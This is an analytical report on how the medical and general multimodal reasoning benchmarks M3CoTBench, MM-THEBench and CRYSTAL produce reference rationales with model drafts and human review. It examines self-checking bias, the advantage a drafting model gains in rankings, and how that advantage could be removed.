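Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented *M3CoTBench* at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. (This is Juntao Jiang's group, not the one that built MME-CoT.) The benchmark has 1,079 medical images with one question each. The images come from 55 public datasets and cover 24 types of examination, from chest X-rays to microscope slides of bone marrow. The questions range from counting polyps to identifying the cause of a disease or its treatment.

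### Questions, answers and drafts

GPT-4o wrote all the questions and candidate answers, using the labels that came with the images. For example, given an eye photograph labelled as a severe corneal infection with an ulcer, it could write a question about possible causes, with bacteria, fungi and injury among the options. Three models then answered each question independently. An experienced doctor read every question and answer, and decided which answer was correct if any of the three models disagreed with GPT-4o. It is sensible to check the answers before showing them to a model that drafts rationales, because a wrong answer can produce a false rationale.

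When a doctor's judgment conflicted with a dataset's label, Jiang and colleagues generally gave the label priority, although they often found labels that looked inconsistent or wrong. They reviewed those cases again with people and models, but don't guarantee that every step is accurate.

A label can also be correct even if the image alone can't establish it. A scan may be labelled COVID-19 because of a laboratory test. A drafting model given the label then has to name visual features that support the diagnosis. The team tried to word such conclusions cautiously, as the "most likely" diagnosis. This wording reflects the uncertainty better, but it doesn't ensure that the named features are in the image.

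GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each drafted steps for every question from the image, the answer and any relevant original labels. GPT-4o then merged the two drafts. A conflict between the drafts, such as one placing a lesion in the left lung and the other in the right, would be a good reason for a person to look at the scan. The paper describes no rule for sending such conflicts to a person, so GPT-4o apparently settled them itself.

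### A template of four steps

Both drafting models had to follow a fixed template. One question shows a retinal scan and asks which examinations should come next. Its reference rationale, in shortened form, is:

| Step | Reference |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Type of image | Scanning laser ophthalmoscopy |
| 2. Visible features | Twisted, swollen retinal veins and widespread bleeding |
| 3. Main conclusion | Probably a blocked central retinal vein |
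| 4. Further analysis | One test would show the circulation, and another would show swelling |

The prompt specified which steps each kind of question needed. Questions about the type of examination use the first two steps, diagnostic questions use the first three, and questions about treatment or causes use all four.

The template limits format drift because each step has a fixed purpose. In M3CoTBench, the second step has to contain an observation and the third a conclusion, whereas some of VRC-Bench's references only give instructions. The labels also let the judge model grade the image type and diagnosis strictly, and grade features and further analysis, which people can word in many ways, more leniently.

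The steps still contain some inconsistencies. The fourth step assesses all eight answer options for an X-ray of an enlarged heart, but for a CT scan of a blocked bile duct it explains only four of the five symptom options and omits weight loss. The reference for a skin lesion gives the image type as "Dermatological image", which isn't one of the 24 types the paper lists.

The steps also differ greatly in size. The enlarged-heart reference has four steps, each worth a quarter of the step recall, but one is just "X-ray" while another contains the verdicts on eight options. On a diagnostic question with three steps, a model gets a third of the recall just by recognising a CT scan.

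### When a doctor would reason in another order

Jiang and colleagues based the template on theories of medical reasoning and on interviews with clinicians, radiologists and sonographers at five hospitals. They don't give the number of interviews. Most interviewees described their work in the template's order. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the four steps are both sufficient and necessary.

That conclusion is too strong. One doctor said that intuition may suggest a diagnosis first, which the doctor then checks against the features. The version that Jiang and colleagues published at ICLR attributes this to "some clinicians". One of the theories the paper cites also describes doctors as repeatedly forming and testing hypotheses, whereas the template goes from features to diagnosis once.

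A different order costs nothing in step recall, which only counts the reference steps that appear. It can affect a separate consistency score, which compares the order of step types across a model's answers to the same kind of question:

Similarity of two paths = step types they share in the same order ÷ steps in the longer path

Suppose a model follows the template on one CT scan, so its path is type, features, diagnosis. On another scan, it proposes liver cancer before checking for a mass, so its path is type, diagnosis, features. Only two of the three steps can be matched in the same order, so the similarity between the paths is 2/3.

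The consistency score compares a model's answers with the path that best fits them, not with the template. If a model used the template order on six scans and started with a diagnosis on four, its consistency would be (6 × 1 + 4 × 2/3) ÷ 10, or about 0.87. If it started with a diagnosis on all ten, it would score a perfect 1. So the score penalises a model for changing its approach, even where a good doctor would do the same, recognising an easy case immediately and working through a hard one feature by feature.

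A model may also lose precision when it proposes a diagnosis and then rejects it. For example, it might write that an eye looks like it has glaucoma, then detect deposits on the cornea and correctly conclude that the eye is inflamed. The judge model splits an answer into single claims and marks those that contradict the reference as wrong, so it could count the glaucoma suggestion as an error, even though ruling out alternatives is part of diagnosis.

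### Five rounds of review

The merged drafts went through five stages of review. The paper reports no results by stage, so the last column of the table is this report's assessment of what each stage is suited to catch.

| Stage | What happens | Faults it can catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student review | A medically trained student reads every rationale and takes doubtful cases to experts | Spelling, format, missing information, plain factual errors |
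| Automated check | GPT-4o examines the image, question and steps | Contradictions and some misread images |
| Specialist review | An expert in that type of imaging examines the flagged steps | Subtle misreadings, but only in flagged steps |
| Discussion | Experts and students settle the problems that experts found | Mistaken corrections and disputed readings |
| Final reading | Experts read every item with its image and answer | Any fault, if the reader looks closely enough |

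One reference describes a white blood cell with a two-lobed nucleus and pink-orange granules, and correctly calls it an eosinophil. Suppose the draft had said the nucleus had three lobes. The student might miss the error because the name of the cell is right. If GPT-4o also accepted it, no specialist would examine the step. The final reader would see a plausible description with the correct conclusion, and could find the mistake only by counting the lobes in the picture.

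Omissions can get through every stage, as the missing symptom in the bile duct reference did. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which studied how people and models detect flawed reasoning, found that both had more difficulty spotting missing premises than inconsistencies or fabrications. A specialist who receives only a flagged step would also have trouble noticing what the rest of the rationale leaves out.

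Sending only flagged steps to specialists is practical in a benchmark with 24 types of examination, because an eye doctor may know little about bone marrow cells. But it makes specialist review depend on the automated check. The paper says the experts who handled flagged steps worked in the relevant type of imaging. It doesn't say this about the final readers, so some unflagged steps may have had no reader who specialized in the right field.

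### GPT-4o checks its own work

The paper calls the second stage "multi-model checking" but names only GPT-4o as the checker. GPT-4o had already written the questions, one of the two drafts and the merged version. If it misread an image while drafting, it may well repeat the error while checking.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk on medical images from five datasets, two of which also supplied images for M3CoTBench. Six small open models answered questions and then judged, in a fresh session, whether the answers were correct. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

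This might only mean that the models were too lenient with all answers, so the researchers also had each model judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

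Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. GPT-4o's rates could be quite different, because it is a larger model and was checking single steps that a student had already edited, while these results concern whole answers. The cause would still be the same, since a model that can't detect a feature while drafting still can't detect it while checking.

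Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, provides some evidence on the other side. When models looked for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts, a top model from another developer did not do significantly better than a fresh session of the model that wrote the texts. However, the two found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Planted errors are also a weak test of shared mistakes, because they don't come from the writer's own misunderstanding.

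A fresh session seems to help models catch errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave errors in an answer they are still writing, but correct the same errors when someone else appears to have made them. GPT-4o's check came after the student's edits, so it was probably a separate request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted rationales, so using it instead of GPT-4o would not have made the check independent. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking in mathematics, Gemini was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. CRYSTAL uses a checking model that took no part in the drafting.

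Asking a model a narrower question may work better than asking it whether a step is correct. Jin and colleagues had a model identify the visual detail that separated two competing answers, then examine the image for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the ordinary check had accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. For a benchmark, a false alarm only takes up some of a specialist's time, so the method could still be worthwhile.

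Even a weak automated check is useful if people also read what it accepts. Suppose GPT-4o checks 100 flawed steps and accepts 71, the average rate in Jin and colleagues' study, and specialists repair the other 29. If the final readers then catch half of the remaining errors, about 36 remain, compared with 50 without the automated check. If the final readers catch 90%, about 7 remain with the check and 10 without it. The quality of the final reading therefore matters much more than the automated check.

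### Unreported results of the review

The paper and its appendices don't report how many steps reviewers changed, how many steps GPT-4o flagged, how many people took part or how long they worked. Jiang and colleagues mention three brief online meetings and other written discussions. The appendices show finished references beside the faulty reasoning of tested models, but no draft beside its corrected version. The team says it has no agreement scores because reviewers did not all work in parallel.

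Two medical experts examined 202 model-written reasoning steps for another benchmark, *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), and found errors in 44, or 22%. About three-quarters of the errors were misread images. M3CoTBench's references have two to four steps each, so at the same rate a careful review would find roughly 470 to 940 flawed steps in the drafts. The true number was probably lower, because the drafting models saw the answers and labels, and the first step is often easy.

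*MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests models that grade medical reasoning, reports that medical professionals judged the original reference reasoning wrong in 12.2% of records. The rate was 17.7% for reasoning written by experts and 5.3% for generated reasoning. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that models write better references, but it does show that reasoning written by experts also needs review. A similar figure for M3CoTBench would help readers judge whether its five stages found many errors or left most drafts unchanged.

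### How the drafting models scored

Jiang and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro but not GPT-4o. Gemini had the highest F1 score for its reasoning steps. The table gives the results for Gemini and four other models in per cent.

| Model | F1 | Step recall | Step precision | Correct answers, with steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.07 | 70.10 | 62.48 | 60.10 |
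| Qwen3-VL-Thinking-30B | 62.15 | 61.01 | 63.34 | 55.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.76 | 63.42 | 58.32 | 58.11 |
| Lingshu-32B | 59.16 | 53.82 | 65.68 | 44.95 |
| GPT-5 | 55.13 | 48.34 | 64.15 | 58.29 |

Gemini's lead comes from recall, where it is almost seven points ahead of GPT-4.1, the next best of the 18 models. It is only fifth on precision. As with GPT-4o on VRC-Bench, the lead could reflect Gemini's part in the drafting or better reasoning. Gemini also answered the most questions correctly when it wrote out its steps. The same uncertainty applies to MM-THEBench, which also tests the model that drafted its rationales.

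GPT-4o is absent from the results, but it judges the steps of every model tested. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is not circular, because two models wrote the drafts, experts corrected them, and the judge compares answers with a reference instead of scoring them without one. The use of a reference is reassuring only if the experts' review removed all of GPT-4o's misreadings from the drafts.

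Any advantage for other OpenAI models over GPT-4o's unrelated competitors must be small compared with the effect of how much a model writes. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are both OpenAI models with almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5's recall was 15 points lower. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5 often skipped the intermediate steps.

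## MM-THEBench: the drafting model is also tested

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted every reference rationale in MM-THEBench and was also tested on it. Huang and colleagues released the benchmark in early 2026. Its 1,340 questions come from eight existing datasets and cover subjects such as mathematics, scientific charts and spatial puzzles. Of these, 1,221 are about images and 119 are about videos. The reference rationales average 4.17 steps, and the longest has 12.

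### Five minutes per question

Gemini wrote the steps and labelled each one as knowledge, perception, reasoning or a combination of these. About half of the steps involve perception. Reviewers then went through each draft in order, checking the label and content of every step, adding missing steps, and checking the final answer. They also judged whether each step was necessary, which matters for scoring because an unnecessary step in a reference lowers the recall of any model that skips it.

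The review took about 120 person-hours, which gives:

120 × 60 ÷ 1,340 ≈ 5.4 minutes per question

1,340 × 4.17 ≈ 5,590 steps, and 7,200 ÷ 5,590 ≈ 1.3 minutes per step

These averages are slightly generous, because reviewers also spent time on questions that the team later dropped.

Five minutes is too short to watch most of the videos and think about them, though it is enough to check a short rationale about a simple diagram. The team excluded clips shorter than two minutes, and one scoring item refers to words spoken almost 38 minutes into a recording. A reviewer can jump to a moment that the draft mentions and confirm it, but this won't reveal an important moment that the draft leaves out.

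Reviewers could mark a question "Too Complex" after five minutes if it was beyond their ability, ambiguous or wrong. The research team inspected every marked question, repaired the faulty ones, and removed those that were too hard for the benchmark's purpose. This gave reviewers an alternative to approving a draft they didn't understand. But the option only helps if the reviewer notices the difficulty, and a fluent draft can make a hard question look easy. Huang and colleagues don't report how often reviewers used it.

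### The audit

After the reviewers finished, the research team inspected a random 10% of each reviewer's work. An item was "unqualified" if it did not strictly follow the guidelines, so either a wrong label or a misread image could disqualify it.

| Unqualified share of the sample | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10% | The team corrects the mistakes in the sample and accepts the rest |
| 10% to 30% | The reviewer revises all their work, and the team samples it again |
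| Above 30% | The team discards all of the reviewer's work and has it redone |

Suppose a reviewer handled 150 questions. The team would inspect 15 of them. If one were unqualified (7%), the team would correct it and accept the 135 it had not inspected. At the same rate, about nine of those 135 would also be unqualified. If the team found two to four unqualified items, it would send all 150 back for revision, and if it found five, it would discard them all.

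Finally, the team checked a 10% sample of the finished data and required a failure rate below 30%. That is a loose limit for references, and the paper does not report the actual failure rate, which may have been far lower.

### Drafting answers that Gemini often gets wrong

Huang and colleagues don't say whether Gemini was given the answer key. Since reviewers had to check the final answers in the drafts, it probably wasn't. When tested on the finished benchmark, Gemini got about 67% of the image questions and 82% of the video questions right. If it was equally accurate while drafting, roughly 420 of the 1,340 drafts ended in a wrong answer. Reviewers would have had to correct both the reasoning and the answer in each of these.

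The worst case is GUI-Agent, a set of 99 questions that ask a model to find a button or icon in a screenshot and give its coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which drafted the references, got only 7% right, while Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, got 66%. The drafts may be better than this score suggests, because a draft can correctly describe which icon to click and roughly where it is but give useless coordinates. Some of the tested models copied the placeholder for the coordinates instead of filling in numbers. Unless Gemini had the answers when it wrote the drafts, though, reviewers must have supplied almost all of the final coordinates.

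### Gemini also wrote the scoring rubrics

MM-THEBench compares a model's steps with the reference and also scores them with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions worth different numbers of points. One question is "Does the model correctly identify the fit line as a horizontal line?" Gemini wrote these questions from the corrected rationales and assigned points to each. Each benchmark question has an average of 6.25 rubric questions, worth an average of 29.4 points in total.

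MM-THEBench adds three general questions to every rubric, on whether the reasoning uses the image accurately, is coherent, and supports the answer. These are worth 23 points, or about 44% of the average total. The judge model, Qwen3-32B, answers all of them without access to the image, so even its answer about accurate use of the image depends on the reference.

People inspected 10% of the rubrics and again required that fewer than 30% be unqualified. Gemini could therefore affect the scoring twice, first by proposing the steps and later by selecting which details of the corrected steps would earn points.

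### How Gemini scored

Huang and colleagues tested 14 models. For ten of them, they could obtain the full reasoning that the model produces before it answers. OpenAI and Google hide this reasoning, so the researchers asked their four models to write out steps in the answer itself. These written steps are much shorter and more selective, which makes the four models comparable with each other but not with the other ten. Their results on the image questions, in per cent, were:

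| Model | Correct answers | Step recall | Step precision | Knowledge rubric | Perception rubric | Reasoning rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.31 | 70.21 | 39.88 | 90.83 | 80.52 | 83.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.35 | 62.76 | 33.15 | 86.16 | 75.94 | 80.03 |
| GPT-5 | 67.87 | 59.19 | 39.56 | 81.70 | 68.36 | 77.03 |
| o3 | 65.55 | 59.57 | 37.50 | 79.09 | 71.84 | 76.42 |

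All four models gave nearly the same share of correct answers. Without GUI-Agent, where none of them exceeded 7%, their accuracy would still be close, at about 72% to 74%, with GPT-5 still slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 11 points higher than GPT-5 on recall and 7 to 12 points higher on the rubrics.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, did not draft anything. It gave the fewest correct answers of the four models, yet it beat both OpenAI models on recall and all three rubric scores. But its precision was the lowest, and its F1 score (42.1) was below GPT-5's (46.2) and o3's (44.8).

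Flash may have gained recall by writing more. If recall and precision count the same matches, recall divided by precision is the number of steps a model wrote per reference step. That ratio is about 1.9 for Flash, 1.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for o3 and 1.5 for GPT-5. Flash wrote about a fifth more steps than o3 but covered only 5% more of the reference. Length explains Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall less well. It wrote about 18% more steps than GPT-5 without losing precision, so its additional steps matched the reference about as often as the others.

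Huang and colleagues warn that they use Gemini 2.5 Pro's results mainly to validate the annotations, not as evidence that it reasons better. They are right about the reasoning, but the results validate the annotations less well than this implies. A low score would have been alarming, because it would have meant that the references no longer resembled any reasoning Gemini would produce, or that the judge was failing to match steps. But one would expect a high score whether the references were excellent or were drafts that reviewers had barely read. Huang and colleagues also don't mention Flash in their warning.

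### Similar steps, shared errors or better reasoning?

One possible cause is that Gemini divides an argument into steps the same way the references do. The judge takes one reference step at a time and looks for an equivalent among the model's steps. It is instructed to ignore differences in wording but to record only a partial match if a step lacks key details. Suppose a reference step reads "the left scale shows 3 kg and the right scale shows 5 kg". A model that gives the two readings in separate steps provides the same information, but each step covers only half of the reference step. Gemini is more likely to combine the readings as the reference does, because it wrote the draft.

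Gemini may also repeat misreadings that reviewers missed, and Flash may share some of them. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, offers some evidence that models from the same family share blind spots. It includes only questions that at least two of five panel models got wrong. The researchers rescored each panel family on questions that qualified without counting its own panel model's errors. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI did clearly better on these questions, and for Meta and DeepSeek the improvement also appeared in the family's other models alone. Google and OpenAI also had models on the panel but showed no clear effect.

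Alternatively, Gemini 2.5 Pro may explain its answers better than GPT-5. This is possible even though the two models are equally accurate, because a model can solve a problem but leave out half of the solution when writing it up, as GPT-5 often did on M3CoTBench. But equal accuracy isn't enough evidence that better explanations account for the 11-point gap in recall.

The judge in MM-THEBench comes from Alibaba, so Gemini's lead can't be the result of a judge favouring its own company's models, which was a possible explanation for VRC-Bench. Huang and colleagues also compared the judge with human experts on 300 cases and found close agreement. However, the experts used the same evaluation principles, so their agreement shows that the judge applies the references properly, not that the references are equally fair to all models.

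The most plausible account is a mixture, in which Gemini's choice of steps and details probably matters more than its wording.

### What happens when researchers swap the references

*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing only the references in a text benchmark in Khmer, the official language of Cambodia. Models from nine families wrote reference answers to 50 questions. Software scores a new answer without a judge model, using keyword rules and how many short sequences of characters the answer shares with the references.

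In one experiment, the researchers used 40 references per question, ten from each of four model families. When they replaced one family's ten references with those of an outside family, the score of the model that had written the replaced references fell by about 0.03 to 0.05 (a typical reference scores around 1 on the fluency part of the scale). Replacing a different family's references changed that model's score by less than 0.01. Models from the same family that had written no references also fell relative to models from other families, most clearly in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families.

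In a separate comparison, letting models keep their own references changed the rank of eight of the 19 models tested. Most of the changes moved models that wrote references above models that didn't. Rankings within each group hardly changed.

This is the best evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro's advantage on MM-THEBench is partly artificial, and that some of it extends to Flash. The size of the effect may differ on MM-THEBench, though. It could be smaller there, because matching character sequences probably rewards shared phrasing much more than Qwen3-32B does, and because nobody had corrected the Khmer references by hand. It could also be larger, because Gemini drafted all the references for MM-THEBench, while each family supplied only a quarter of them in the experiment.

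Studies of judge models also find that models are biased towards their own family's output. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models caption 4,500 images and score all of the captions. After adjusting for each model's caption quality and each judge's leniency, they found that all 12 models still scored their own captions higher than expected, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was among the stronger ones. In one example, Gemini gave its own caption a high score even though it contained a hallucination. This is a reason for caution about letting Gemini decide which visual details earn points in a rubric.

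Turning the criteria into yes-or-no questions does not stop judges from favoring their own text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that software could check, such as whether a text contains commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met when the text was their own. MM-THEBench's judge might therefore favor the Qwen3-VL models, which belong to the same family. The paper's results for Qwen are fairly reassuring. On programming tasks, Qwen3-4B passed its own failures 2.2 times as often as those of unrelated models, but the ratio was only 1.08 for the 30-billion-parameter model, which is closest in size to MM-THEBench's judge.

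Hiding the models' names does not help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. The judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. So the preference apparently depends on the content or style of the text rather than the name attached to it.

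Family preference is not universal, however. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests models that operate software tools, models scored only 0.5 points higher on average on tasks written by their own family, but individual models varied widely in both directions. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on its family's tasks and 46.4 on the rest, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower on its family's tasks. Some of this variation may be due to chance differences in task difficulty. But it affected the ranking: GLM-5.1's overall score of 50.3 put it clearly ahead of the third-placed model, and the two were level when tasks from GLM-5.1's family were excluded. A small average effect therefore doesn't rule out a large effect for a particular model, including Gemini.

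### The same problem in machine translation

Translation researchers faced this problem years earlier. They often score a translation with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences the translation shares with a human reference. An agency can produce that reference more cheaply by correcting a machine's output, which is called post-editing.

WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, forbids post-edited references. In 2020, the agency that supplied its English–Czech reference broke the rule. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel became suspicious because the anonymous online system ONLINE-B had the highest BLEU score, although human raters preferred a system from Charles University. They hired two translators to write independent references, and the agency later admitted the post-editing (*Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*,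 2021).

| Measure | ONLINE-B | Charles University system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU with the reference edited from ONLINE-B | 41.11 | 35.88 |
| BLEU with the first independent reference | 31.08 | 36.50 |
| BLEU with the second independent reference | 26.39 | 30.17 |
| Human rating (out of 100) | 70.5 | 82.8 |

The advantage that ONLINE-B got from the edited reference is:

Drafting advantage = lead with the edited reference − lead with an independent reference

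This is (41.11 − 35.88) − (31.08 − 36.50), or about 10.7 points, with the first independent reference and 9.0 points with the second. Either amount is enough to rank the worse system first.

The agency's editor improved ONLINE-B's translation from 5.62 to 8.17 out of 10 for overall quality, as scored by human raters. Some mistakes survived. For example, ONLINE-B had turned a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at a mansion into a dinner near the mansion, and the editor made Taco Tuesday the name of the restaurant. But most of the bias came from good phrases that the editor had no reason to change. MM-THEBench could be biased in the same way even if its reviewers corrected every false step.

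Post-editing can produce better references than translating from scratch. *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of producing translations. Human correction of a top machine translation was in the best group for both language pairs, and cost an estimated 60% as much as a new human translation. The corrected versions still closely resembled the machine's originals, so a reference can be accurate and cheap but still unfair to use for ranking the system that drafted it.

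The drafting system's advantage depends on how much people change its drafts. *IndicQE-APE* (2026) tested systems that correct machine translations into Indian languages, using human corrections as references. For three of the four languages, no system beat the uncorrected translation's score. The exception was Hindi, where editors had left only 0.5% of the test translations unchanged. MM-THEBench's correction rate would help show how much its drafting model benefits, but Huang and colleagues don't report one.

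Edited references can also become unfair to newer models. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, studied 24,220 English–Hindi translations that an older system had produced and people had corrected. The corrected text was closer to the old system's version in 55.3% of cases and closer to a newer model's in 23.7%. The researchers trained the newer model in several ways. The method that improved quality most, according to a judge model, had the lowest BLEU score, although professional translators confirmed that it had improved the model. A model trained to imitate the corrections had the highest BLEU score but hardly improved.

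BLEU exaggerates the problem because it counts matching words. Scoring methods that respond to meaning should be less vulnerable. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) states this in its title for metrics that learn from human ratings. The protection is incomplete, though, since COMET, a trained metric, also ranked Dhaipule and colleagues' best method last. A judge model that compares reasoning steps can ignore phrasing, but it still rewards a model for choosing the same steps as the reference.

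### How to remove the advantage

The simplest remedy is to leave the drafting model out of the ranking. Huang and colleagues come close to this with their warning, but they still list Gemini 2.5 Pro with the other models, and it has the highest step and rubric scores. Removing Pro would also leave Flash, from the same family, in the ranking. To be safe, a benchmark with one drafting model would have to exclude that model's whole family from its step rankings, which is a big loss if the family includes some of the best models.

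If several models draft the references, none of them has to be excluded from testing. Loem and colleagues score each model without its own references, and DynamicMCPBench also publishes a ranking that omits the tasks written by each model's family. MM-THEBench could have divided its 1,340 questions among drafting models from three companies, with little change in reviewers' work. Any model would then have about 890 questions whose references its own family had not drafted. Direct comparisons would have a smaller sample, with only about 450 questions neutral between a Google model and an OpenAI model if both companies' models had supplied drafts.

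Having several models each draft a rationale for every question would avoid this but give reviewers more to read. Merging the drafts into one reference, as M3CoTBench did, spreads the advantage among the drafting models without removing it.

Benchmark builders can also look for references that stay too close to a draft. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes a check that rejected supposedly human translations if they were very similar to one translation engine's output and much less similar to another's. For reference rationales, a similar check would compare each one with new solutions from the drafting model and from an equally capable unrelated model. References much more similar to the drafting model's solutions would need another look.

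The most informative step for an existing benchmark would be to redraft some of its references with a different model. At 5.4 minutes per question, people could correct new drafts for a tenth of MM-THEBench in about 12 hours. A model from a company outside the comparison would be a better choice than GPT-5, whose own advantage would replace Gemini's if it wrote the drafts. The formula for ONLINE-B would then estimate how much of Gemini's 11-point lead in recall over GPT-5 comes from having written the original drafts.

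## CRYSTAL: four models draft, a fifth checks, a person approves

CRYSTAL, which Barrios and Jin released in March 2026, uses four models from different families to draft its reference rationales. Its 6,372 questions come from existing datasets of mathematics problems, charts, school science and photographs.

### How four drafts become one reference

The drafting models are freely downloadable and come from the Qwen-VL, InternVL, Gemma and Llama families. Each model receives the image, the question and the correct answer, and writes a list of short steps. Software then pools the steps, usually 20 to 60 per question. To merge similar ones, it measures their similarity with an embedding model and links any two steps whose similarity reaches a threshold. (The threshold is 0.45 in the supplement's text but 0.70 in the caption of an example, where 48 steps are reduced to 8.) Linked steps form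 a cluster, and the software keeps only each cluster's medoid, the step with the lowest average dissimilarity to the others.

In an invented example, a photograph shows two bicycles against a café wall and a third chained to a lamp post. The café door is shut. The question is how many bicycles there are, and models A to D draft the reasoning steps.

| Cluster | Steps in the drafts | Step kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
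| Wall | A: "Two bicycles lean on the wall"; B: "Two bikes stand by the wall"; C: "Three bicycles lean on the wall" | A's |
| Lamp post | A: "One bicycle is chained to the lamp post"; D: "A bike is locked to the lamp post" | A's or D's (a tie) |
| Door | D: "The café door is open" | D's |

In the first cluster, let the similarity be 0.80 between A and B, 0.95 between A and C, and 0.75 between B and C. Dissimilarity is 1 minus similarity, so the averages are:

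A: (0.20 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.125

B: (0.20 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.225

C: (0.05 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.150

The software keeps A's correct count. But if B and C had a similarity of 0.85, C's average would fall to 0.10, and the software would keep "Three bicycles" even though two of the three models counted two. Deng and colleagues found that embedding models are barely sensitive to numbers, so the software doesn't reliably favor the majority's count.

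The false step about the door also stays in. The supplement describes no minimum cluster size, so a step that only one model wrote is apparently kept. The method is therefore a union of the four drafts rather than a vote, which leaves out less than a single draft would but also includes each model's mistakes. If each model independently added its own false step to 10% of items, about 34% of the merged drafts (1 − 0.9⁴) would contain at least one false step.

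Barrios and Jin say the process was inspired by the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. CRYSTAL's drafting models, however, never see each other's steps. If an item fails a later check, the models just draft it again.

### The two checks

A fifth model, Molmo-72B, checks the merged steps against four criteria. The steps must not contradict each other, they must not make unexplained jumps, anything they claim about the image must be visible in it, and they must lead to the stored answer. If an item fails, the four models write new drafts, up to two attempts.

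Trained annotators then apply the same criteria, so their review explicitly covers visual grounding, which OMIBench's guidelines did not. The annotators see the image, question, answer and merged steps, and mark whether the steps are correct. They can edit the steps on the screen or reject the item, which restarts the whole process. For a subset of items, two annotators work separately and a senior annotator settles their disagreements.

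Barrios and Jin don't report the number of annotators, the time per item, the size of that subset or how often the two annotators agreed. At MM-THEBench's pace of 1.3 minutes per step, CRYSTAL's 74,000 or so steps would take about 1,600 hours.

Fewer than 5% of the items, or at most 318, went back for new drafts after either check. This figure leaves out everything that annotators fixed on the screen, so it is not a correction rate. A low return rate could come from good drafts or from lenient checking.

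At least one reference in the supplement seems like it should have been sent back. In the problem, two people time a snowboard with and without wax, and the task is to choose the question their experiment can answer. Option A compares wax with no wax, and option B compares a thin layer with a thick one. The steps in the reference correctly lead to option A because the experiment did not test thickness, but the stored answer is B. Unless the B is a misprint, Molmo and the annotator both missed that the steps contradict the answer.

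### When agreement between models is evidence

CRYSTAL relies on different models correcting each other, although it doesn't count votes. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, if each voter is better than chance and their errors are independent.

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, examined the second condition with 17 vision-language models from eight families. On one set of questions about photographs, whether a model was right had a correlation of 0.67 with other models in its family and 0.53 with models outside it. A standard formula converts such a correlation, *r*, into an equivalent number of independent voters:

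Effective voters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.53, four models from different families are equivalent to 4 ÷ 2.59, or about 1.5, independent voters. A fifth raises this only to 1.6. The estimate is rough because it concerns answers rather than steps, and because part of the correlation comes from some questions being hard for every model. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result for text, where nine models from seven families provided about two independent votes. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the loss.

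Models with different names can also share an origin. Barrios and Jin call Molmo-72B architecturally distinct from the drafting models, but its developers built it on Qwen2-72B, a language model from the Qwen family. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection. The study also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so stronger drafting models would not necessarily be more independent.

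Shared errors are most harmful when the models also choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Models also have trouble with the same images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted the failures of 24 models on visual reasoning tasks into eleven causes, such as misreading which way an object faces. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the models that failed did so for the same cause. This makes it more likely that they all made the same false statement, but doesn't prove that they did.

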